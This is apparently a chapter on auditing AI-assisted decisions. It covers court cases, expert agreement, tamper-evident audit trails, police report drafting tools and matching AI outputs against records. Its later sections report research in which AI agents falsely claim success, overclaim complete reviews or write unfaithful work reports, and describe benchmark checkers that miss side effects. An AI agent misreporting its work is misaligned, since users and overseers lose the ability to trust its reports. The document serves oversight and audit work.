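A checker who follows this reasoning needs to examine the score and the personal data behind it as well as the lender's final refusal, and find out how often lenders depart from what the score suggests. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low. In Victoria, by contrast, about 6 of every 147 flagged cases end in a fine, so the flag alone does not determine the outcome. If the police fined 146 of the 147, the checker would have to find out whether the AI was unusually accurate or the officers rarely questioned it.

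In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a computer template, which generated a letter offering to accept a lump sum that included interest. The officer did not see the finished letter before it went out. Mr Pintarich paid the sum, but the tax office later said he still owed interest. The Full Court of the Federal Court held, by two judges to one, that the letter was not a decision to cancel the remaining interest, because no officer had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law should adapt to automation and warned that people must be able to rely on what officials send them.

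Under the majority's approach, the checker must show that the letter went out and that the register matches it. The checker also needs evidence that someone with the authority to decide actually reached the conclusion in the letter. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer program's decision as the official's own, so the checker has to read the law that applies to the record.

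The two judgments are compatible because *SCHUFA* concerned a person's data protection rights, while *Pintarich* concerned whether an official decision existed at all. *SCHUFA* is a reason to check the automated output even when a person takes the last step, and *Pintarich* is a reason to check that a person actually took it.

### When experts disagree

Qualified people may disagree about whether a record meets a reference standard. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists used the same guidelines and transcripts to judge which of an AI system's warnings were meaningful. The specialists agreed only slightly to fairly, so the system's measured accuracy depended on whose judgments were used as the reference.

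Experts seem to agree more often on whether a statement is correct than on how much it matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of research papers. The pairs agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8 per cent of cases, but on how significant it was in only 59.9 per cent. Severity grades are therefore likely to be less reliable than error counts.

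The 85.8 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because two people who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. A common measure called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The scientists' kappa was 0.28, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80 per cent agreement. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gave 0.82 for the same judgements. A report should therefore state the raw agreement, the measure used and its result.

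At least two experts should first judge the same cases without seeing the AI's verdict or each other's. How to resolve their disagreements depends on the question. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish questions with a factual answer, such as whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, from questions on which clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether a note is complete enough. A third expert can settle the factual questions by going back to the evidence, under rules agreed beforehand. For the rest, the checker should keep the differing answers and report the disagreement, because forcing a single answer would hide it.

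*Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) gives an example of such rules. The researchers ruled on every disagreement between an AI judge and a clinician's labels, accepting whichever was right and dropping 19 uncertain items from the count. However, reviewing only disagreements misses any cases where both sides made the same mistake. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also reviewing a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

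Suppose two clinicians review 1,000 notes. Both find a serious error in 40 of them, and they disagree about another 60. The error rate could be anywhere from 4 to 10 per cent. A third clinician checks the transcripts and settles 45 of the 60, finding 20 real errors, but the other 15 remain a matter of opinion. The range is now 6 to 7.5 per cent. Reviewing ten times as many notes would reduce sampling uncertainty, but if clinicians kept disagreeing at the same rate, the gap between 6 and 7.5 per cent would remain.

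## Keeping an audit trail that does not depend on the AI system

A checker can compare a record with the evidence only if somebody kept the evidence. An organisation so needs an *audit trail*, a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what went into a case, what the AI produced, what people and programs changed, and what action followed. The outsider also needs reason to trust the trail, because an AI system that wrote its own history could repeat its errors there, and a company could remove the evidence of its mistakes if it were able to edit the history unnoticed.

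### What to store for one case

The table returns to the imagined claim for a housing allowance.

| What to store | Example | What nobody could tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The input, both as received and as the model read it | A 23-page file, and the text of its first 20 pages | That the model never saw the payslip on page 23 |
| The raw output | The model's full answer, giving an income of $2,900 a month and $34,800 a year | Whether the model or the parser made a mistake |
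| Versions and settings | The model, its instructions, the parser, the threshold and the rate table in use that day | Which other claims went through the same faulty version |
| Each conversion | The parser saved 34,800 as the monthly income | Which step changed the value |
| Human edits, with names and times | An officer changed 34,800 to 2,900 at 14:12 on 3 March | That the software got it wrong and a person corrected it |
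| The action sent | An instruction to pay $385, with its unique number | Whether a second payment came from a repeated instruction |
| The reply of the system of record | The register's confirmation of the values it saved | Whether the register saved what the office sent |

The last two rows also allow software to compare the action with the record automatically.

Each program should write its entry when the step happens. If the office rebuilt the history a year later from its current settings, it would find the current rate table, not the one it used for the claim. The Victorian department lacked the records to be certain which AI version its cameras had been running. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, part of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI, suggests recording the system version, who changed the system, under what authority and why. It also mentions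 "enabling or disabling" the capture of inputs and outputs, so a checker should ask whether an agency enabled it.

An organisation can test its audit trail by trying to use it. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a regular exercise in which staff reconstruct one recent case from the records, clearly enough for an independent reviewer to follow. He suggests allowing 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. A failed drill reveals a gap that someone should fix and retest, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing. Someone outside the team should draw the case at random, since staff who choose their own will probably pick a well-documented one. Some drills should use a passed-over case, because its records are likely to be the thinnest.

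### Who writes, holds and can change the trail

An audit trail is independent of the AI system to the extent that the organisation prevents the system from writing, storing or changing the entries.

The model should not write the entries in the audit trail. If an AI agent reports that it refunded a customer, the report may be wrong. A separate program that passes the agent's commands to the payment system can record each command and the reply, regardless of what the agent reports. A model's explanation of its answer is not independent evidence either, because the same model generated it and it may not describe how the model reached the answer.

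The AI supplier should not be the only one to hold the entries. Draft One, a program from the American company Axon, drafts police reports from body camera audio. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for reports written with it in August 2024, the department struggled to find them. According to the digital rights organisation EFF, an Axon representative first said that the software had no filter for such reports, then exported a list for the department from the company's internal tracking.

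Victoria has a similar weakness in its camera program. The department measures its contractor, Jenoptik, against 21 performance indicators, eight of which concern the accuracy of the cameras, the AI and the human reviewers. It checks some indicators by sampling Jenoptik's data itself. For others it accepts the figures Jenoptik reports, and the Victorian Auditor-General's Office pointed out that the department therefore cannot be sure they are accurate. The department has agreed to verify them independently.

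Nobody who could benefit from altering an entry should be able to do so unnoticed. This includes database administrators, who can often change entries without going through the program that wrote them.

### Software independence

Research on elections offers a clear definition of this kind of independence. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) calls a voting system *software-independent* if people could still discover a wrong result even when nobody has noticed the software fault or tampering behind it.

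When voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them, officials can discover a wrong total by counting the ballots by hand, even if nobody has noticed the fault in the scanner's software. With a paperless voting machine, the software produces the only record of each vote. If it stores a vote for the wrong candidate, a recount will include the same error.

The definition requires only that someone could detect the error, not that the software be perfect. Someone still has to count the ballots to detect it.

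Under the definition, traffic-camera fines are independent of the AI, but most decisions not to flag a vehicle are not. When the police fine a driver, they have a photograph taken before the AI examined it. Anyone can look at it and disagree with the AI, so the photograph works like a paper ballot, though it still depends on the camera. When the AI finds nothing, the system normally deletes the photograph within a day. If an update made the AI miss half of all phones, nobody could use the deleted photographs to discover the error.

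### The Horizon cases

The UK Post Office's Horizon scandal, which did not involve AI, is the best-known example of people losing disputes because the only detailed record came from the software in question. Fujitsu's Horizon system kept the accounts of post office branches, and the sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to make up any shortfall it showed. From 1999, the Post Office relied on Horizon's figures to prosecute hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting.

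In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

Horizon had an audit trail, but it lacked all three separations. The system wrote the entries. Its supplier Fujitsu held the detailed data, and Fujitsu's staff could alter the accounts. Sub-postmasters could not obtain the detailed data themselves, and in many cases the Post Office prosecuted without obtaining it. A person accused because of a computer record therefore needs access to the audit trail, as well as an assurance that one exists.

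### How a hash chain reveals changes

Having another organisation keep the trail reduces the risk of tampering, but that organisation could also alter it. A *tamper-evident* trail lets people detect changes even if they cannot prevent them. Most designs use a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code called a *hash*. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

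In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

*h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)*

Here *H* is the hash function, *entry i* is the new entry, *h(i−1)* is the previous entry's hash, and *h(i)* is the new entry's hash. Suppose the benefits office logs three events.

1. The parser saves an income of 34,800. The program hashes this entry to get *h(1)*.
2. An officer changes the income to 2,900. The program joins this entry to *h(1)* and hashes them together to get *h(2)*.
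3. The office sends a payment instruction. The program joins this entry to *h(2)* and gets *h(3)*.

If someone later changes the first entry to 2,900 to hide the parser's mistake, the entry will no longer match *h(1)*. They could calculate a new *h(1)*, but then *h(2)* and *h(3)* would be wrong. An auditor who has an old copy of *h(3)* can recalculate the chain and see that someone has changed the history.

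Detecting changes to a hash-chained log requires an earlier copy of its hash, because a person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it, leaving a chain with no visible fault. The office should send its latest hash at regular intervals, perhaps every hour, to someone outside its control, such as an auditor, who can then detect any change to the entries it covers. Entries written since the last delivery can still be changed without detection.

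### How a Merkle tree proves one entry

A hash chain is inconvenient when an outsider wants to check one case. To connect one claimant's entry to the hash the auditor holds, the office would have to supply every later entry, including those about other people.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this. With eight entries, the program hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing to get two, then one, called the *root*. The office sends only the root to the auditor.

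To prove later that the fifth entry was in the log, the office supplies the entry and three hashes: one of the sixth entry, one of the seventh and eighth together, and one of the first four together. The auditor hashes the fifth entry, combines that hash with the sixth's, combines the result with the hash of the seventh and eighth, and then combines that with the hash of the first four. If the final result equals the root, the auditor knows that the fifth entry was in the log and that nobody has changed it, without having read the other seven.

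Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so the office can prove that one entry is among a million with about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). With SHA-256, a common hash function that produces 32-byte hashes, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, less than a short email.

Neither method proves that an entry is true or that the log is complete. If the parser saves the yearly income as the monthly one, the wrong number will still pass the hash check. A payment that never reached the logging program leaves no gap in the chain, so finding missing entries requires a count from another source, such as the bank's own list of payments.

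### A recorder for AI agents

AI agents need more detailed audit trails than traffic cameras do, since one task may involve thousands of commands and the harm may come from their order. In an international statement on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They note that the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

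Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and measured one such system. For every action, it records eight things:

- the action that the model proposed
- the safety rules that checked it, and their verdicts
- any human approval, with the person's identity
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and earlier results the agent had used
- the versions of the software
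- any other agent that delegated the task.

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because of privacy and contractual limits.

It combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and publishes each batch's root on a blockchain, a public database that no single organisation controls. The researchers tampered with ten places in a log of 10,000 events and counted how often the verification program detected the tampering.

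| Type of tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The bottom row confirms that an outside copy is needed, because a second, internally consistent history looks genuine until someone compares it with a root that was already outside the operator's control.

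With everything switched on, recording an event typically took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain text log, although about one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds while the program prepared a batch for publication. Each event used 512 bytes. The researchers estimated that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. For a system recording 208.4 million events a year, the number of assessments Queensland's cameras had in 2024, publication would cost about $4,800 a year at the lower price. A year's records would take up about 107 gigabytes, not counting the photographs.

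Many organisations could leave out the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain and storage that prevents overwriting are enough for internal audits. If two organisations already trust the same auditor or timestamping service, using it may be cheaper and simpler than publishing on a blockchain. A blockchain is more useful when they are in dispute and neither trusts the other's choice of intermediary. The researchers did not measure these alternatives.

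Organising entries into fields also made the log easier to search. In a staged incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, of which only one was relevant. A search of the recorder's fields returned only that entry. The test's design favoured the recorder, because the researchers wrote both the incident and the questions, and compared the recorder with a plain text log rather than an established audit product.

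Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the design. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. An intruder who takes over the computer can write false entries from then on. If the operator loses the stored contents, the hashes prove only that something existed. Most of the tests used artificial events, and only 38 events came from real agents, all doing programming tasks. The results are good evidence that making tampering evident adds little overhead, but not that the recorder would capture everything a real agent does.

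### Police reports without a first draft

Hashing helps only if the organisation saves the raw output. EFF reported in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One, an AI tool for writing police reports, did not keep the drafts it generated. Officers edited the text in a browser window and copied it into the police report, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate, because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

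Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor does not have to save every draft. EFF replied that a word-processed draft has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of the software and the officer. For checking purposes, EFF has the better argument. If the final report wrongly states that a suspect made a threatening gesture, the first draft would show whether the error came from the software or the officer, while without the draft the only evidence is the officer's memory.

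Courts have begun to notice the gap. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes two cases before the same court commissioner in Arizona. In one, he released a suspected drunk driver because he could not find probable cause. An AI program had helped to write the officer's statement, the officer's original account was missing, and the commissioner could not tell which parts the AI had written. In the other, which involved Draft One, he found probable cause for the less serious charges but gave the report limited weight because it said little about how much the AI had contributed. (He rejected the most serious charge for a different reason, a lack of evidence that the alleged victim feared imminent injury.)

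Since January 2026, California has required police who write a report wholly or partly with AI to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. For the same period, they must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio that went into the report. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, the report must also name the AI program and carry the officer's signature confirming that the facts are true. The governor signed the law, Senate Bill 524, on 10 October 2025, making California the first US state to require police to disclose AI-written reports, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*.

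These requirements are narrower than the list at the start of this section. An earlier version of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have required police to keep every draft. With only the first and last versions of a report, a checker can see what changed but not when, or in how many steps. The law also doesn't require the trail to include the AI model's version, so police who discovered a fault in one version might not be able to find all the reports it had affected.

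Axon has since changed its software. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting that saves the original draft. The company had planned to introduce this setting in December 2025, and it is off unless the police department switches it on. Another option deletes the draft along with the footage, and the guide warns departments not to use it if they keep reports for longer than footage. In California, deleting the draft while keeping the report would break the law.

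Before the software writes a draft, an officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. The audit trail notes that the officer did so, but the system does not store the officer's words. If the original draft contains a false statement, comparing it with the footage may therefore not show whether the error came from the AI or the officer. The officer can also ask for a shorter or longer version before accepting the draft, and the guide doesn't make clear which version the software saves.

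Other parts of the trail have improved. In 2025 the police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only by searching for a disclosure it required in every report. Axon now provides a department-wide usage report. The trail also records the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge each time an officer requests a draft. If a department has blocked the software for felonies, a supervisor can see when an officer entered "felony", got no draft, changed the entry to "misdemeanour" and tried again.

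More police forces may soon need such records. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police have a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a drafting tool. San Diego's police, who had banned AI-written reports earlier in the year, asked suppliers in July for information about AI report-writing tools. Departments outside California can still use Draft One without saving the original drafts unless state law forbids it. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for police chiefs in Massachusetts, advises them to be ready to prove how a report was created.

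### Recordings that the software erases

Medical scribe software can lose evidence at an earlier point if it erases the audio after transcribing it. In the earlier example, a scribe transcribed a dose of 50 milligrams as 15. The note would match the transcript, and without the recording nobody could show that both were wrong.

The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Nabla's AI medical scribe, which used OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, erased the original audio for what the company called data safety reasons. This concern is legitimate, since a recording may contain family matters that don't belong in a medical file. But without the recording, a doctor who reviews the note days later can't check it against what was said, and researchers can't measure transcription errors in real consultations. Suppliers can change such settings at any time, so a clinic should find out what its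 own scribe keeps and for how long. It could keep each recording until the doctor has signed the note, and keep a small random sample for a few weeks longer to check the transcripts.

### When the law requires deletion

Privacy rules can require an organisation to destroy the evidence that a checker needs. Victoria sets a limit of 24 hours for keeping images that the AI rejects, 30 days for those that a person rejects later, and six months for those kept for monitoring.

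The Victorian Auditor-General's Office found that the department had kept images past the six-month limit, partly while checking the AI's accuracy. The department's procedure for these checks also allowed it to keep images indefinitely if it used them to improve the AI, which the regulations do not permit. Other old images were in emails that staff had sent to Jenoptik to ask why it had rejected a case. Jenoptik had also included images in backups that it kept for seven years, and fixed this in February 2026 because of the audit.

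The department said it had kept some of the images because the same audit office had asked for information during an earlier audit of revenue from fines. It had not told the auditors that complying would break the limit, and said it did not know it could refuse. The auditors found no evidence that it had considered the regulation. To prevent an audit request from contributing to a breach in this way, an organisation should agree a deletion date with the auditor before handing over personal data, and list every place where copies may remain, including emails and backups.

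An organisation in this position has several ways to reduce the conflict.

| Approach | What someone can still check | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every image for longer | Any individual case | It stores pictures of millions of people who did nothing wrong, and Victoria would have to change its rules |
| Delete the image but keep its hash, the AI's score and the software version | That the AI processed the vehicle, when, and with which version | Nobody can tell whether the AI was right |
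| Encrypt the images and destroy the key at the deadline | Any case until the deadline | Afterwards nobody can check the images, and the law may not accept this as deletion |
| Keep a random sample for a short time, then only the reviewers' verdicts | How often the AI misses offences across all vehicles | Nobody can check a case outside the sample |

Encryption is most useful for backups, because destroying the key also makes forgotten copies unreadable. In systems that calculate each file's key from a shared key, such as the agent recorder, deleting a file's key does not make the file unreadable, because anyone with the shared key can calculate it again.

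The random sample is the best of these approaches for measuring missed offences, and Victoria's six-month allowance for monitoring appears to permit it. The AI there did not flag roughly a million vehicles a month between July 2023 and September 2025. If the department kept one in every 1,000 of those images, people would have about 1,000 a month to examine. If it held each one for the full six months, it would have about 6,000 at any time, compared with about six million if it kept them all. After reviewing an image, it could delete it and keep the verdict, the date and the software version, but not the number plate.

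The department has to draw the sample within the first 24 hours, before the system deletes the rest. It should control the program that draws the sample, and the program should pick images at random, without using the AI's score. If Jenoptik or the AI chose which rejected images to keep, the evidence about missed offences would depend on the system that had missed them.

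## Matching every output with the action taken and the record made

Once an office has an audit trail, a program can compare the output, the action and the record in every case, before anyone draws a sample. This comparison, called *matching*, can detect a bad transfer even when the cause is unknown.

### Matching rules for a benefits office

The table applies the main rules to the imagined claim for a housing allowance.

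| Rule | What the program compares | Fault it would find |
|---|---|---|
| One record per output | Each output with the payments and register entries for that claim | The bank paid twice, or the register has no entry |
| Equal values | Each copied field, one by one | The model gave a monthly income of $2,900, and the register has $34,800 |
| Permitted range | Each number with limits set in advance | The weekly allowance is $3,850, although the highest rate is $600 |
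| Correct person | The claimant number on the upload with the number on the file | The allowance is in the file of someone with the same name |
| Correct order | The times of the output, the approval and the payment | The office paid before an officer approved the claim |
| Read-back | The values sent with the values later read from the register | An overnight program restored the old income |

The program should check outputs against the register in both directions. This finds outputs that were never recorded, as well as entries with no matching output, such as a fine for a driver whose photograph the AI did not flag.

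A test for equal values works only where software copied the value. The weekly allowance is calculated, so the program has to repeat the calculation with its own copy of the published rates.

Each rule also needs a deadline. A payment due tonight, for example, counts as missing only if the bank has no record of it tomorrow.

### How totals can deceive

Many offices check a transfer by comparing totals, but this misses errors that cancel out. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs in a month, each for a payment of $385. If 12 never reach the register and another 12 reach it twice, the register still has 10,000 entries totaling $3.85 million.

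| Comparison | Outputs | Register | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | 10,000 | 10,000 | Pass |
| Total amount | $3,850,000 | $3,850,000 | Pass |
| Number of different case numbers | 10,000 | 9,988 | Fail |

The totals agree because the 12 extra entries make up for the 12 missing ones. The match need not be a coincidence, since a program that transfers claims in files of 12 would cause this error if it sent one file twice and skipped the next.

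Matching on the case number shows that 9,976 outputs have one entry, 12 have none and 12 have two. It also identifies the 24 claimants. If the payments had varied in size, the total amounts would probably have differed, but the difference would not have shown how many people the error affected.

To match each output with its action and record, software must assign the case a number before the AI processes it, and every later program must pass that number on. A name and date of birth aren't enough, because two people can share them. If one claim leads to several payments, each payment needs its own number, or the second week's payment will look like a duplicate of the first.

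### How the same number prevents a second payment

A unique number also makes it safe to resend a payment instruction when the reply is lost. Programmers call a number used this way an *idempotency key*. The bank stores the number with the result of the payment, and if the same number arrives again, it returns that result without paying twice.

Services keep these numbers for a limited time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for programs that AI agents operate, keeps them for 24 hours by default, so an identical instruction sent 30 hours later would take effect again. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a draft internet standard lets each service set the period and does not explain how clients can check that their retries fit within it. An office should therefore work out the longest possible delay between two attempts, including a weekend breakdown,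 and compare it with the bank's limit.

AI agents make this matching harder because they may decide for themselves whether to retry an action. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated office tasks, such as billing customers, with deliberately introduced faults. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5 per cent of cases, because they usually checked the record first. When the original request was still in transit, they created duplicates in 56 per cent of cases. Checking the record did not help because the delayed request had not yet changed it.

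Li proves that no agent can solve this problem by checking alone unless it knows the longest time a request can take, because until a delayed request arrives, the record looks the same as if it had failed. Waiting helps only if the agent waits long enough. In a test with delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking still allowed duplicates in 16 per cent of cases. Without the long wait, but with every action accepting a key, the rate was 8 per cent.

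The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again. None of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused a duplicate. The software around the agent should therefore set the key and keep the agent from changing it. Because Li caused the faults on purpose, these rates measure how agents respond to a fault, not how often duplicates occur in normal work.

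### Reading the record back

After saving an entry, a program should read it back from the system of record, since a reply of "success" does not prove that the right values are there. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) uses an invoice as an example. The check must compare the invoice number and amount as well as find the invoice's row, because the system may have saved only part of the invoice.

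Their check can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It needs "unknown" because some databases take time to show a change, so a program that reads too soon may see the old values. Li measured the effect in cases where a confirmation was lost and the agent read the record before trying again. Agents created duplicates in 13.4 per cent of these cases when the record could be out of date, and in 0.8 per cent when it was always current. A program that gets "unknown" should wait and read again, and pass the case to a person if the result is still "unknown".

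The program should also repeat the read-back the next morning, to catch changes made overnight.

### The laboratory interface check

A federal regulation (42 CFR 493.1291) requires clinical laboratories in the United States to have systems that ensure test results are "accurately and reliably sent" all the way to the final report. For example, an instrument measures the potassium in a blood sample and sends the number to the laboratory's computer, which passes it to the patient's record. *"Meaningful use" of electronic health records and its relevance to laboratories* points out that the laboratory is responsible for this transfer even though it may have little control over the record system in a doctor's practice.

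The inspection manual of CMS, the federal agency that oversees these laboratories, adds that they must periodically verify results sent from outside laboratories or from their own other sites. It tells inspectors to ask how the laboratory ensures that the data received match the data sent. Someone can check this by comparing a result on the instrument's printout with what the doctor sees, including the patient's name, the test, the number, the unit and the normal range. A benefits office could compare the model's output with the letter the claimant receives in the same way.

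Published failure rates for these checks are hard to find. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites related research in which transcription errors made up 2.6 per cent of laboratory mistakes, but doesn't show how often a transfer fails, because the figure is a share of mistakes rather than of all results. The review recommends automatic transfer because people make copying errors. With automatic transfer, however, a wrong setting can affect every result of the same kind.

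A number can also be transmitted correctly but with the wrong label. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* compared the standard codes that two institutions used for the same tests and found that three of the six codes examined did not agree. Some codes were out of date, and others described the wrong method. A matching program should therefore compare codes and units as well as numbers.

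### Three accounts of an agent's task

When an AI agent finishes a task, such as cancelling an order and refunding the money at a customer's request, there are three accounts of what happened: the agent's report to the user, the log of its commands and the replies to them, and the final state of the database.

| Agent's report | Log | Database | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | No cancellation command | Order still open | The agent never acted |
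| Done | Command sent, reply "success" | Order still open | The command had no effect, and the reply was wrong |
| Done | Two refund commands | Order cancelled, two refunds | The agent acted twice |
| Failed | Command sent, no reply | Order cancelled, one refund | The action worked, but the reply was lost |

In the first three rows, a customer who relied on the agent's report would think that everything was in order.

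In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' reports with the database in 9,876 simulated customer service conversations with eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In airline and retail tasks, they claimed success in almost half of their failures. In telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3 per cent. Advani suggests that this check may explain the lower share, but cautions that the telecoms tasks differed in other ways too. About 6 per cent of all the conversations ended in a false claim of success.

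Asking another AI model to read the conversation was a poor substitute for checking the database. The five models Advani tried were only slightly to moderately better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. Confident closing messages tended to mislead them. None of the five models was from the latest generation.

Some false reports can't be detected from the database, so a checker needs the log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. They counted a file as covered if the log showed that the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By this lenient measure, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agents explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5 per cent they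 did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

False reports are also common in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that agents had written for software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed a problem with missing database tables, but its code had discarded every instruction for creating them. The developer discovered this only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. The 37 per cent is a share of reports, not of claims, and a long report can contain one bad claim among many good ones.

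The log can also be wrong. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined MedAgentBench, a test in which agents work with simulated patient records. They found that the agent receives a message saying each new entry was "accepted and executed successfully", although no code saves the entry. The test's designers documented this simplification in their paper, but the agent gets no warning of it, and the grading program accepts the message as evidence. A log from this system would show a series of successful entries, but a read-back would find none of them.

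*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) measured how well AI-based checkers detect commands that have no effect. Each checker's score was its detection rate minus its false alarm rate, so a perfect checker would score 1. Two checkers that could read the log scored −0.10 and −0.20, meaning they flagged sound cases at a higher rate than faulty ones. A checker that compared the log with the final state scored 1.00.

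Buyers may have to ask suppliers about such comparisons. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents on agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly described logs or similar monitoring, but only four clearly described independent validation. Suppliers may have checks they do not describe publicly.

### Checking the final state

*τ-bench* (2024) made final-state checking a common way to test customer service agents. The agent handles a request by changing a small database, and a program compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. The designers wrote each task to have only one correct final state. For some tasks, the program also checks the agent's answer for required text. The agent's claims of success don't affect the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) confirmed that the method rejected an otherwise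 correct run after the researchers corrupted one database entry.

An office can work out the expected change from the approved output, even though real cases have no answer key. If the output orders a payment of $385 to a claimant, the database should gain one record of that payment and otherwise stay the same. A program can check this by comparing copies of the database from before and after the task, or by reading the database's change log.

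### Faults in the checkers

An agent that does nothing can pass some τ-bench tasks. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, just as ignoring the request would. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. The benefits office has the same problem, because a claim that it refused and a claim that nobody opened both result in no payment. It can tell them apart if it records every refusal with a case number and a reason.

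Other checkers overlook changes that nobody requested. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined a task in which an agent asks coworkers to pay their share of a dinner. When Abrich repeated the last payment request in a correct run, the checker still passed the run. It matched requests by recipient without counting them, so it treated two requests to the same person as one. A matching program that looks only for "a record with this case number" would make the same mistake. Abrich changed this checker and another with the same gap to require an exact number of new entries. The two checkers then rejected all six runs with duplicates and accepted all six correct ones.

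In a second set of tests, on filling in forms, a checker that ran once after submission passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Abrich designed these errors after reading the checkers' code, so the results prove that the checkers can miss such errors but don't show how often agents make them.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found a similar gap when agents caused the damage themselves. In one task, 20 runs damaged a record, and the checker scored 18 of them as successes. It checked only the status field named in the goal, but the agents had changed other fields, such as the description or the closing notes. Comparing the whole database revealed the damage.

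Automatic checkers can also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs that checkers had marked as failures and judged 15.3 per cent of those verdicts wrong. In some cases the checker had rejected an acceptable answer, and in others the task was impossible. In an office, such mistakes would give staff false mismatches to investigate.

An office should therefore test its matching program before relying on it. *Veritas* (2026) describes running right and wrong answers through a checker to see which it accepts. In one set of 82 tasks, the researchers found 27 whose checker accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. The benefits office could make a test copy of its register, then delete one entry, duplicate another, change a digit in a third and alter a field that no output mentions. The program should report all four changes and nothing else.

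### When a wrong output matches perfectly

Matching checks only whether a record agrees with the output, so it does not detect wrong outputs. If software mistakes a driver's wallet for a phone, the resulting fine can still pass every rule because it corresponds to one output, names the right driver and carries the right date. If 300 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and the office records all 10,000 accurately, the matching program will report no errors.

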